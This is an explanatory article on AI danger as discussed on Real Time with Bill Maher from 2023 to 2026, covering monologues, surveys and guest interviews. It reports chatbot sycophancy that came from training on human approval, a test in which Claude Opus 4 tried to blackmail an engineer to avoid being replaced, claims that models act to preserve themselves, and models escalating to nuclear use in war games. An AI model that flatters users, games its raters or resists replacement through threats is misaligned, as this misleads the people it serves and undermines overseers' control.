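# AI danger on Real Time with Bill Maher, 2023–2025

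## The programme, its audience and the AI news of 2023

*Real Time with Bill Maher* is a weekly American talk show that mixes political comedy with interviews and debate. The subscription channel HBO has broadcast it on Friday nights since February 2003. Artificial intelligence became a recurring subject on the programme in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text. Over three seasons, Maher and his guests discussed dangers ranging from chatbots that flatter lonely people to extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all humans. Maher was joking in January 2023 that ChatGPT had replaced him, and by 2026 he was calling for a shutdown of AI development.

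Maher, born in New York in 1956, is a stand-up comedian. Before *Real Time* he hosted *Politically Incorrect*, a panel show that ran on Comedy Central from 1993 to 1997 and on ABC until 2002, according to LateNighter's *HBO Renews Real Time With Bill Maher Through 2028*. He belongs to no party. He endorsed the Democrats John Kerry in 2004 and Barack Obama in 2008 and has attacked Donald Trump for years, but he also mocks the left. In September 2023 he told a guest that he was "fed up with woke, too". His guests come from both parties, and HBO promotes the programme on that mix.

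### How an episode runs

The episode of 20 January 2023, which opened the programme's 21st season, followed the usual order. The online magazine InsideHook published a recap. Maher began with the monologue, a stand-up routine on the week's news, and spent much of it on events since his last episode two months earlier, including the scandal over George Santos, a new congressman who had invented large parts of his life story. He then held the lead interview, a one-on-one conversation, with William Barr, Trump's former attorney general. Next, he moved to a table for the panel with two guests, the Republican congresswoman Nancy Mace and the writer Andrew Sullivan, and they argued about the federal debt ceiling and violence in schools. Maher usually breaks up the panel with a short comic piece.

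The hour closes with New Rules, a run of short jokes followed by one long comic argument. That night Maher joked that he wanted his body composted to grow marijuana, and the long argument was about why Santos had appealed to voters. Afterwards Maher and all three guests recorded Overtime, an extra 10 to 15 minutes of discussion based on viewers' questions. The first topic was the regulation of large technology companies, which Maher described as one of the few things the left and right agree on.

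The monologues and New Rules are prepared comedy. In the interview, the panel and Overtime, Maher can plan his subjects and questions, but he and his guests answer one another on the spot. Two writers' strikes roughly illustrate this division. When HBO brought the programme back without its writers during the strike of 2007–08, New Rules disappeared for five episodes, although Maher still performed a full opening monologue each week. In September 2023, during another strike, Maher announced that he would return with only the unscripted portions.

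A remark from New Rules carries more weight as evidence of what Maher thinks than one from the opening monologue or the panel, because he and his writers work on the long argument beforehand and he delivers it without a guest to interrupt him. It is still comedy, and a line may overstate his view to get a laugh. Overstatement is a bigger problem in the monologue, where a joke need not belong to any argument. In the panel, Maher may mean exactly what he says but not have thought about it for long.

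Guests from different parties do not guarantee a debate. InsideHook's reviewer complained that Maher, Mace and Sullivan were "largely on the same page" about schools, and found the result dull. Since January 2022 the programme has aired at 10 p.m. Eastern time from a recording made at 7 p.m., which leaves little time for second thoughts. HBO's press page, Warner Bros. Discovery's *Real Time with Bill Maher*, still describes it as a "weekly live show".

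### *Club Random*

Maher's podcast, *Club Random*, began in 2022. He talks to one guest at a time, with no panel or studio audience. Play Podcasts' directory entry for the show lists 258 episodes up to May 2026, with a median length of one hour and 27 minutes, so a typical conversation lasts longer than a broadcast of *Real Time*. The show covers politics, although its publisher promises talk about "everything but politics". In March 2026 Maher and the author Sam Harris argued over Maher's dinner with Trump, and in May his guest was Senator John Fetterman.

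The podcast is useful for studying what Maher believes about AI because he has time to develop a thought and doesn't have to work towards a punchline. But the informality also makes any single sentence weaker evidence, because people say things in ninety minutes of banter that they would cut from a script. The podcast also has a commercial tie to the AI industry, since the notes to several episodes from early 2026 list Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, among the advertisers. Those adverts date from after the three seasons covered here, and they are not evidence that a sponsor influenced what Maher said.

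### Who watches

In 2023 an average of about 760,000 Americans watched each Friday broadcast on HBO, based on the 23 episodes of that season with a published rating. Audiences ranged from 600,000 on 27 October to 900,000 on 27 January. The broadcast has lost most of its viewers over a longer period.

| Broadcasts | Average US viewers on HBO |
|---|---|
| 20 January to 3 March 2017 (7 episodes) | 1.87 million |
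| 20 January to 28 April 2023 (13 episodes) | 0.80 million |
| 6 October to 15 December 2023 (10 episodes) | 0.71 million |
| 19 January to 12 April 2024 (11 episodes) | 0.71 million |
| 17 January to 28 March 2025 (10 episodes) | 0.61 million |

These cable ratings leave out people who stream the programme on HBO Max. When HBO renewed the series in January 2026, Warner Bros. Discovery's *REAL TIME WITH BILL MAHER Renewed Through 2028* credited it with "continued audience growth" but gave no number. That growth could be consistent with the cable ratings if viewers moved from cable to streaming. Los Angeles Times' *Bill Maher gets two more seasons of ‘Real Time’ on HBO* (2012) gave a much larger "gross audience" of 4.1 million an episode. That total adds repeats, recordings and on-demand viewing to the first broadcast, so it is not comparable with the ratings above.

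In February 2023 CNN, which then had the same parent company as HBO, began showing Overtime late on Friday nights, and in March it began repeating the main programme on Saturdays. LateNighter's *Real Time With Bill Maher Repeat Tops CNN’s Weekly Ratings* reports 900,000 viewers for the repeat of 12 April 2025, about 50% more than the average HBO broadcast earlier that year. That week was unusual because Maher spent twelve minutes describing his visit to Trump at the White House, and the repeat drew CNN's largest audience for a Maher rebroadcast since 1 March. Still, on some weekends the repeat probably reaches more people than the original.

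Clip viewers are harder to count. HBO puts segments on YouTube, but a view there may come from any country, last only a few seconds or be a repeat by the same person, so adding views to ratings would produce a meaningless total. AP-NORC's *More catch-up with late-night shows through clips than watch the full program* (2025), a survey of 1,182 American adults about late-night television in general, gives some idea of how much clips matter. In August 2025, about 60% said they had seen at least one clip from a late-night show in the previous year, and half had watched all or most of an episode. Only 15% watched a full show every week. HBO, which has an interest in showing that clips matter, quoted the news site Mediaite in Warner Bros. Discovery's *HBO Renews REAL TIME WITH BILL MAHER Through 2026*. Mediaite ranked Maher sixth among the most influential people in news media in 2023 for his ability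 to "dominate Saturday's social media buzz". Someone who watches only a clip may see two minutes on AI without the rest of the interview.

The best available figures on viewers' politics date from October 2014, when YouGov found that 49% of Americans had watched Maher's show at some time. Liberals were more likely to have watched it, and more than half of conservatives never had. Among those who had watched, 56% viewed Maher favourably and 39% unfavourably.

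Counting everyone who has "ever watched" a programme overstates its current audience. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2211208* (2022) surveyed 2,211 adults just before the 2023 season. It counted 923 of them as viewers of *The Daily Show*, a rival satirical programme, but only 311 of those had seen it in the past month. If Maher's audience behaves similarly, about a third of the people who say they have watched him have done so in the past month.

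Late-night television audiences generally lean Democratic. AP-NORC found that 65% of Democrats had watched all or most of a late-night episode in the past year, against 52% of independents and 35% of Republicans. The gap was narrower for clips, at 76%, 57% and 52%. Maher's audience may differ because he has spent years criticising the left and inviting Republicans onto his show. It probably leans liberal and includes a substantial minority who do not, but any percentage for 2023 would be unreliable.

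No one has measured how this coverage affected viewers' attention to AI or their opinions about it. Ratings show only how many people had the programme on. To isolate its influence, researchers would need to compare people who saw a segment with similar people who did not, and to question both groups before and after. Without that comparison, they could not tell whether a viewer's worry about AI came from the programme, from newspapers, from using a chatbot at work, or from an existing fear that led the viewer to click on the clip.

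### The AI news of 2023 and the strike

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twelve days after Maher finished his previous season, so the January 2023 premiere was his first chance to mention it on the programme. "This is not even me. I'm not even here," he said, in a joke about the chatbot's potential to replace people. InsideHook's reviewer grouped the line with Maher's jibes at cryptocurrency and at Kevin McCarthy, the new Speaker of the House. At this point Maher was treating AI as a novelty to make fun of, and the only danger he joked about was that it could take his job.

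OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, then published an open letter, dated 22 March, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers whose work underlies modern AI. They argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to a pause. No leading laboratory stopped. *Real Time* was on air throughout this debate, and Musk was the lead guest on 28 April.

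The programme then went off the air for 22 weeks. Production shut down when the Writers Guild of America, the union that represented Maher's writers and other film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May. Among other things, the writers wanted limits on studios' use of AI to produce or rewrite scripts, and they won some in the contract that ended the strike.

The timing mattered for the programme's treatment of AI because extinction risk reached the front pages in those same weeks. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government should regulate powerful models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should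 be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The May statement differed from the March letter in two ways that shaped later arguments on television and elsewhere. It did not call for a pause or any other measure, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it. Leaders of AI companies also signed it, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, alongside Hinton and Bengio. After that, a talk-show host could no longer present extinction risk as a fear that only outsiders held, but he could ask why people who had signed the warning were still building the technology.

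Maher could not ask the question on *Real Time*, which was off the air for five months during the writers' strike. InsideHook's *After Five Months, Bill Maher Returned to “Real Time”* notes that his podcast, *Club Random*, continued through the summer. *Real Time* had 24 episodes that season, compared with 35 the season before and 36 the season after. Maher planned to return without his writers on 22 September, but he postponed and came back on the 29th, two days after the strike ended. His lead guest was Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida and a Republican presidential candidate, and most of the hour was about domestic politics, according to InsideHook's review.

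### The surviving record

Sam Harris, who had been warning publicly about AI since 2016, was on the panel that night. InsideHook's reviewer reported that the panel discussed race and the investigation into Trump and Russia. He did not mention AI. Harris may never have raised it, or the reviewer may have left it out because he found the quarrel over Russia more interesting.

The same uncertainty applies to much of the three years. Evidence of what people said consists mainly of official clips, episode lists with guests and dates, HBO's weekly guest announcements, and press recaps. Complete episodes exist as video and as audio podcasts, but few full transcripts are in print. A clip is reliable for wording and tone, though HBO's staff choose where it starts and stops. A recap may quote a single line, as with the ChatGPT joke, and omit the sentences around it. The guest lists are complete, but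 they do not show what the guests discussed. A count of how often AI came up on *Real Time* would therefore be a minimum, and its absence from a recap is poor evidence that nobody mentioned it.

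## The New Rules monologues on AI

Maher devoted the long New Rules monologue to AI twice between 2023 and 2025. Both monologues were about chatbots that please people too well, as lovers in February 2025 and as flatterers in August 2025. In April 2026, he used the same segment to demand that AI development stop because it might wipe out humanity.

### ChatGPT as a prop

On 3 February 2023, Maher said he had asked ChatGPT whether "today's woke revolution" had anything in common with Mao's Cultural Revolution, and that it had replied, "How long do you have?" Daily Caller News Foundation's *Bill Maher compares the ‘woke’ mob to enforcers of Mao’s Cultural Revolution* (2023) quotes the joke from a piece about activists who hound people on Twitter. Maher used ChatGPT only to deliver the punchline, and the joke would have worked just as well with a historian.

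No New Rules monologue mainly about AI has turned up from 2023 or 2024. Thirty clips on *Real Time*'s YouTube channel, from roughly spring 2024 to mid-March 2025, are labeled "New Rule", but only "In Love with A.I." mentions AI in its title. Many of the others are about the election and the two parties. Maher may still have discussed AI in monologues on other subjects, and these clips don't cover the 2023 season. Even on the night in 2024 when he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil about AI, he used New Rules for dating advice, according to InsideHook's *Bill Maher and Ray Kurzweil Debated AI on a New “Real Time”*.

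He was already writing about romance with machines by then. His book *What This Comedian Said Will Shock You*, published in May 2024, has a chapter on "digisexuals". He told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that they "are not interested in human contact". TheWrap's *Bill Maher Explores ‘Digisexuality’ in New Book* reports that Maher compared them to the hero of the film *Her*, a lonely man who falls in love with the voice of his operating system.

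### "In Love with A.I.", February 2025

The first of the two monologues aired on Valentine's Day and lasted nine minutes. The biologist Jerry Coyne summarised it in *Bill Maher’s Latest Rule* (2025) on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Maher began with the rising number of American women who have relationships, or act out romances, with AI companions. He attributed their choice to the faults of men, who cheat and dress like John Fetterman, the senator known for his shorts and hooded sweatshirts. A woman can set up a chatbot to be caring and have whatever temperament she likes, but Maher still preferred the old-fashioned kind of man.

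A month before Maher's monologue, The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025) profiled a woman, under the name Ayrin, who had customised ChatGPT into a boyfriend called Leo. She soon used up the free messages and paid $20 a month for about 30 an hour, which still wasn't enough for her. Nothing connects the profile to the monologue, and Coyne's summary mentions no study or statistic.

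Surveys support the premise that many women use romantic chatbots, but men use them more. The Institute for Family Studies' *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don’t Have to Accept Them* cites research by the Wheatley Institute, a centre at Brigham Young University, in which nearly one in three young men and one in four young women had chatted with an AI system that simulates a romantic partner. The two institutes later surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 for a report described in Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*. Of those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% said they regularly talked to a romantic chatbot, and men were again slightly more likely to do so. Focusing on women let Maher satirise men's failings, but he left out the larger group of users.

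In this monologue AI companions are hardly a danger at all. They are a verdict on the competition.

### The flattery monologue, August 2025

The second monologue closed the episode of 8 August 2025. Press accounts date it only as "Friday" or "this week", but the guests named in InsideHook's *Bill Maher and Guests Talked Caitlin Clark and AI Flattery* match those in Warner Bros. Discovery's *REAL TIME WITH BILL MAHER August 8 Episode Lineup*.

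Maher began by saying that people no longer read and instead ask a chatbot, which is sometimes right and sometimes wrong but always flatters them. Fox News' *Bill Maher slams AI for 'a-- kissing' its human users* quotes his example of someone who asks whether it is safe to drink lumpy milk and gets the answer "great question". He blamed customers for the flattery, arguing that Americans are "extremely needy", so companies sell them praise along with everything else. His examples included the Apple Watch, which congratulates its owner on a workout, the navigation app Waze, which congratulates drivers on arriving, and the language app Duolingo, which told him he was "on fire" when he had only learned how to say "please" in Spanish. He also complained that Cologuard, a home test for bowel cancer, congratulated him on putting a stool sample in a box.

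Maher then turned to Trump, whose taste for "sycophants and yes-men" he saw in the whole country. Finally, he suggested that people who get constant praise from their devices will lose patience with a romantic partner who nags and has opinions. His example was Ani, a flirtatious anime character that Musk's company xAI had added to its chatbot Grok a month earlier.

One step in this argument is weak, because the apps and the chatbots flatter people in different ways. Someone at Duolingo writes a line of praise in advance, and everyone who finishes the lesson sees it. A chatbot flatters a person in response to what they have just typed, so it can endorse their false belief, grievance or bad plan, which a navigation app that celebrates an arrival can't do.

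The chatbots' tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, comes partly from training. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. People tend to like agreement, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a model may exploit such quirks in its human evaluators without giving better answers.

One example was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and it listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns. OpenAI concluded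 that a training signal it had added, based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, had weakened other signals that had kept sycophancy in check.

Two months after the monologue, Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues measured the problem in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did when responding to the same kinds of personal questions, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got sycophantic advice about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic model more.

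That is good evidence for two of Maher's points, that chatbots flatter people more than other people do and that users reward them for it. There was another sign of demand for flattery the week he spoke. On 7 August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, and so many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. The experiments also suggest a more ordinary threat to relationships than people falling in love with chatbots, which Maher joked about. Asking a chatbot who was right in an argument with a spouse may be enough to harm the relationship.

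### The 80% survey

Maher's main statistic was that 80% of Generation Z, people born between about 1997 and 2012, would be open to marrying an AI. The figure came from an April 2025 poll of 2,000 people by Joi AI, a company that sells AI companions. The company was changing its name from EVA AI at the time and needed publicity for the new one. NDTV's *GenZ Believes They Could Marry AI, Replace Human Connections* (2025) reports that the 80% said they would marry an AI if it were legal. In the same poll, 75% thought AI companions could fully replace human relationships, a result that suits the company equally well.

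When TechRadar published *Would you marry an AI?*, Joi AI had not sent the journalist any of the survey details he had requested, including how it found its respondents. He also asked his own followers on two social networks, and fewer than 10% said yes. His followers are not a representative sample, and Joi AI's respondents may not have been either, but other researchers have also got much lower numbers. *And on the topic of AI* (2025), from YPulse, a company that studies young consumers, directly disputed the 80% three months before Maher repeated it. *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, from the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage, reports a poll the institute carried out with YouGov.

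| Survey | Respondents | Question | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joi AI | Generation Z | Would marry an AI if it were legal | 80% |
| YPulse | Aged 18 to 24 | Interested in an AI or virtual girlfriend or boyfriend | 17% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Under 40, neither married nor cohabiting | Open to a romantic partnership with an AI | 7% |

The questions differ, so some gap is expected. But marriage is a bigger commitment than having a virtual girlfriend and should attract fewer people, so the 80% figure is almost certainly far too high. Without it, Maher can still make his argument about flattery, but he can't support his picture of a generation about to abandon human partners.

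Looser kinds of companionship are much more common. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research centre at Elon University, 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots. These interactions included asking for advice on important decisions and acting out romances.

### "Shut the whole thing down", April 2026

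Neither of the 2025 monologues was about extinction or loss of control. Those subjects came up elsewhere on the programme, in Tristan Harris's warnings and in a passing remark Maher made in May 2025 about unplugging robots. Maher made extinction the subject of New Rules on 17 April 2026. He wrote on X afterwards that he had considered doing the piece without jokes, for the first time in 23 years, because he felt so differently about this issue from any other he had covered.

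Maher began with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had declined to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to selected companies so they could repair their own systems. Maher called the recipients, which included Apple, Amazon and JP Morgan, "you know, the good guys" (LateNighter, 2026). He pointed out that a model that can fix security flaws can also exploit them, which was Anthropic's own reason for the restriction. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was unsure how much better Mythos was at finding them.

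Maher then turned to the people in charge. He said that if the makers of AI are scared of it, it is time to "shut the whole thing down" until somebody understands what is going on. TV Insider's *Bill Maher Takes Bold Stance on AI With Dire Warning* gives the full demand, which includes no further detail. Unlike the signatories of the March 2023 open letter, Maher did not specify how long the shutdown should last or who should carry it out. Taken literally, his demand would cover homework chatbots as well as Mythos.

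In much of the rest, Maher criticized the character of five men, calling them "sociopaths" and "practically robots themselves". The insults don't bear on whether AI is dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton also doesn't belong in the group, because he doesn't run an AI company. Maher made a better point when he asked whether anyone had a plan for a machine that can outthink people, or whether the companies meant to build it and see what happened, "like getting the cat high".

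#### The 20% chance of extinction

TheWrap's *Bill Maher Slams Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Other Tech Leaders* reports Maher's figure of a 20% chance of extinction without giving its source, which is most likely Hinton. In December 2024, Hinton told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. If that was Maher's source, he quoted the top of the range and left out the 30-year period. Hinton also said in 2024 that he personally thought the danger was above 50%, but gave the lower range in public to allow for colleagues who disagreed.

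*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5%. That is still an extraordinary number for researchers to give about their own field, and Maher's argument would be nearly as strong with it.

Maher compared Hinton's 20% estimate of extinction to Trump's odds of beating Hillary Clinton in 2016. That is about right, since *The New York Times* gave Trump 15% on the eve of the election and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him 29%. The comparison is the best part of the monologue because viewers remembered that Trump won. But it makes the extinction figure sound more solid than it is, because election forecasters can test their methods on earlier elections, while Hinton's number is an expert's guess with no earlier cases to test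 it against.

Maher's other authority was Musk, whom he called "the smartest" on this subject. He quoted Musk's 2017 description of AI as "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and his 2018 remark that it "scares the hell out of me." Musk has since founded xAI, whose chatbot Maher had ridiculed in August.

#### Nuclear weapons in war games

To support his claim that AI programs are "psychopaths", Maher said that in war games they "choose the nuclear option far more than humans do". He was probably referring to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had published two months earlier. Payne had three leading models play the heads of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Payne did not have humans play the same games, so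 his result cannot show by itself that people would have been more restrained.

Earlier studies had less dramatic results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi, Anka Reuel and colleagues tested five older models. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, but they rarely launched nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) comes closest to Maher's comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional US-China crisis to 214 national security experts and to models simulating them. The experts and models broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions.

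Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines American war games from the Cold War and finds that their expert players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Compared with Payne's 95%, that reluctance makes Maher's claim plausible for recent models. His "far more" goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has run people and current models through the same scenarios. None of these studies tested his explanation that the programs have no conscience.

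#### The benefits he left out

Maher mentioned AI's benefits mainly to mock them. "I thought it would have figured out cancer by now," he said in a passage quoted in InsideHook's *Bill Maher on AI*. Instead, he complained, it could write people's emails and make obscene pictures of SpongeBob with Stephen Hawking. Repeating his August argument, he called AI a "sycophant" that seduces everyone with flattery, and he accused its users of "selling your humanity for bar tricks". InsideHook's reviewer thought the segment was more incisive than much of Maher's criticism of technology.

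Coyne disagreed. In *Bill Maher's new rule* (2026), on Why Evolution Is True, he wrote that Maher gave the chatbots "overly short shrift" and ignored their productive uses. One of his readers, a 75-year-old student, wondered whether Maher had ever used a chatbot. Google's Gemini had helped the reader build a website, write a data-search program and repair a microwave. The reader also mentioned AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, whose developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

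AlphaFold is a fair reply to the joke about cancer but a poor one to the argument about extinction, because even curing a disease does not make a one-in-five risk to everyone acceptable. An answer to that argument has to show either that the risk is much smaller or that the benefits depend on building the dangerous systems. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom TheWrap quotes alongside Maher, had addressed the second point in October 2025. He asked why companies couldn't build one tool to help cure diseases and another for national security, without making something smarter than humans. AlphaFold is that kind of tool. Maher's case would have been stronger if he had demanded a halt only to superintelligence.

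Nobody shut anything down. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

### The graduates, June 2026

Maher returned to AI in a New Rules monologue that aired on 5 June. He talked about new graduates, who feared for their jobs and had booed commencement speakers for praising AI. This time he was more generous about the technology, saying that everyone wants "the good parts of AI", such as help with medical mysteries and clean energy. But he said most people will never use it for those, and that for them it is "a lobotomy with a monthly fee".

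Maher told the graduates to "fight for humans" and make sure that machines do not completely replace them. Coyne complained in *Bill Maher's New Rule* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) that Maher never explained what this would involve. Coyne mentions no call for a shutdown in his account of the monologue.

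## One-on-one interviews about AI

Maher discussed AI seriously in at least three of his 95 lead interviews from 2023 to 2025, with Musk, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the technology critic Tristan Harris. The true number is probably higher, since his other lead guests included Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, and the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Musk argued on the programme in 2023 for regulating AI, but Maher's April 2026 monologue quoted warnings Musk had given in 2017 and 2018. AI was rarely the advertised subject of the interviews. Streamline, a website that lists programmes available to stream, describes the guests on all 35 episodes of 2025 without mentioning AI.

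### Elon Musk, April 2023

Musk was the lead guest on 28 April 2023, in the last episode before the writers' strike. Maher wrote afterwards that he had wanted Musk on the programme "more than any other" guest. They talked for about twenty minutes, so Maher skipped the comic piece he usually does in the middle of the panel.

Maher and Musk spent much of their interview agreeing about the "woke mind virus", Musk's name for a left-wing culture he considers hostile to merit and free speech. According to InsideHook's *Elon Musk Visited “Real Time” To Talk AI and Social Media*, AI came up only near the end, after Maher admitted he didn't understand Musk's wish to have more babies and raise them on Mars.

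Musk argued that if AI may endanger the public, some public body should watch the companies so that they don't "cut corners". A company that skips safety testing can release its product before a more careful rival, and a regulator that imposes the same tests on everyone removes that advantage. Musk had signed the pause letter a month earlier, but on the programme he asked for something milder, since companies can keep building under a regulator. He did not explain whether this body could stop a dangerous project or only inspect it, which would greatly affect how much protection it gave.

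Musk also had a stake in AI regulation. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) had appeared ten days before the broadcast. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left after a power struggle with Altman (Fortune, 2023), and he was now asking for oversight of an industry in which OpenAI was ahead of him. This doesn't make the proposal wrong. A regulator would have bound his new company too, and he had been calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" for years. But his stake was the obvious thing to ask about, and Maher doesn't ask about it in any of the published recaps.

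In his 2023 interview with Elon Musk, Maher called him a genius and told him, "I think you're right about almost everything." Mediaite's *‘Back To You Being a Genius’* described the interview as "fawning". Jacobin's *Bill Maher’s Slobbering Elon Musk Interview Was an Insult to Our Intelligence* complained that Maher had abandoned his usual irreverence, and in Salon, Kelly McClure's *Bill Maher calls Elon Musk "a likable guy"* (2023) mocked the compliments one by one. The criticism is fair, and two years later Maher himself scolded chatbots for milder flattery.

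Mediaite and McClure did not mention AI. InsideHook's reviewer was bored by the agreement about wokeness but thought the AI exchange was "much more interesting viewing". In Pakistan, Geo News put the call for a regulator in its headline, *Elon Musk reiterates AI regulation, suggests institution for oversight* (2023). Whether readers thought Maher's biggest interview of the season had been about AI therefore depended heavily on which account they read.

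### Tristan Harris, October 2023

Harris used to work at Google as a design ethicist, thinking about how products affect their users. He became widely known through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about the harms of social media, and he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the same subject. The entertainment site Icon Vs. Icon lists him as Maher's lead guest on 13 October 2023.

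His comments to Maher that night received little press coverage. Hamas had attacked Israel six days earlier, and both panel guests, James Kirchick and Matt Duss, write about foreign policy, so reviewers had other topics to cover.

In the spring of that year, Harris told the NBC presenter Lester Holt that the release of ChatGPT had been like "firing the starting gun", because every other company then believed it had to release its own system or lose to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces part of the conversation, which NBC promoted with the phrase "race to recklessness". Musk made the same argument when he worried about cut corners, but he left out the companies' motive. Harris had already made the argument about social media, where companies competed for attention by making their products more addictive.

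### Ray Kurzweil, June 2024

Kurzweil appeared on 28 June 2024 to promote his new book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He has predicted for decades that people will merge with AI and become vastly more intelligent, an event he calls the Singularity. Maher introduced him by saying that the only time he had ever thought about AI was "the one Spielberg movie I didn't like". He was joking, since he had already interviewed Musk and Harris about AI.

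Maher began by asking Kurzweil for expert explanations, but became more sceptical as Kurzweil went on. Maher raised "grey goo", an old thought experiment in which tiny machines consume everything on Earth to make copies of themselves. Kurzweil replied that nuclear weapons also threaten humanity, but no such catastrophe has happened. Maher answered that AI has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction.

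That was his best reply in these interviews, and it holds up well. Under mutually assured destruction, two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked first, so neither gains by attacking. This depends on each side knowing who struck it and on leaders who want their country to survive. If deterrence is part of why nuclear war has not happened, the absence of nuclear war is no reassurance about a technology without that deterrent.

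Deterrence works badly most clearly when people lose control of an AI system. Once they can't stop it, they have nothing to threaten it with, and a company that loses control by accident never chose to attack anyone. Deterrence also works badly against a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, since the group may have no territory to lose and may not care about surviving.

Maher's point is less certain when applied to governments. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that something like nuclear deterrence is possible. Under what they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", any state that tries to dominate the others with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or, at the extreme, bombing its data centres. But a breakthrough inside a data centre may not be visible at all, unlike a missile launch, which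 is visible within minutes, so a rival could easily strike too late or strike a project that was no threat. Even if the scheme worked, governments would have to build it deliberately, so Maher was right that nothing of the kind protected anyone in 2024.

Kurzweil's comparison has another weakness, which Maher did not bring up: the record he relied on was partly luck. The world came close to nuclear war in 1962, and in 1983 a Soviet officer decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

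In a 2017 interview with Fortune, Kurzweil called biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI "potentially existential risks", but argued that technology has historically helped people more than it has hurt them. However, a long record of net benefits is little evidence against a danger that would end that record the first time it happened.

Maher asked, "What about….jobs?" Kurzweil said that technology has always eliminated some work and created other work. When Maher asked what the new jobs would be, InsideHook reports, Kurzweil didn't answer and said instead that he did not see the matter as humans against AI. It is unfair to expect anyone to name the jobs of 2044, since few people in 1900 could have predicted web designers. But the historical pattern held because machines took over some tasks while people remained better at the rest. If AI can eventually do all of them, it can do the new jobs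 as well. Kurzweil's solution is for people to merge with AI and gain the extra intelligence themselves. He conceded more in a conversation on the podcast network TWiT, saying he expected that "we will need to provide some stipend to everybody".

Maher sounded unconvinced. He worried that a life spent mostly in virtual worlds would be bad for the body and said he didn't know whether he wanted "to live in this brave new world". He then invited Kurzweil to return in 20 years.

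### Whitney Cummings, June 2025

The comedian Whitney Cummings, who had a robot copy of herself made for her act, was the lead guest on 6 June 2025. According to InsideHook's *Whitney Cummings and Bill Maher Talked Robots on a New “Real Time”* (2025), she offered Maher a sex robot at a discount, complained that her double had stayed young while she had aged, and claimed that it had breastfed her baby. None of this was about danger, but Maher seemed partly serious when he said that he used to swear at his car and now speaks to it politely, adding, "That's sick." People treat a machine as a person once it answers them, even if they don't believe it is one, and chatbot companies benefit from this habit.

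Two weeks before the broadcast, Anthropic had released its model Claude Opus 4 and reported that, in a test, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Maher's next technology guest told him about results like this.

### Tristan Harris, August 2025

Harris returned for a one-on-one interview (Icon Vs. Icon, 2025) on 1 August 2025, in the first episode after the summer break. About 366,000 people watched on HBO, the lowest published figure of that season. Maher asked what had changed in the industry since Harris's last visit. Harris answered "AI uncontrollability", meaning that AI models try to preserve themselves when threatened. InsideHook's *Bill Maher Returned From Summer Break With AI On His Mind* quotes him as saying that the problem was not one company but "the nature of AI itself".

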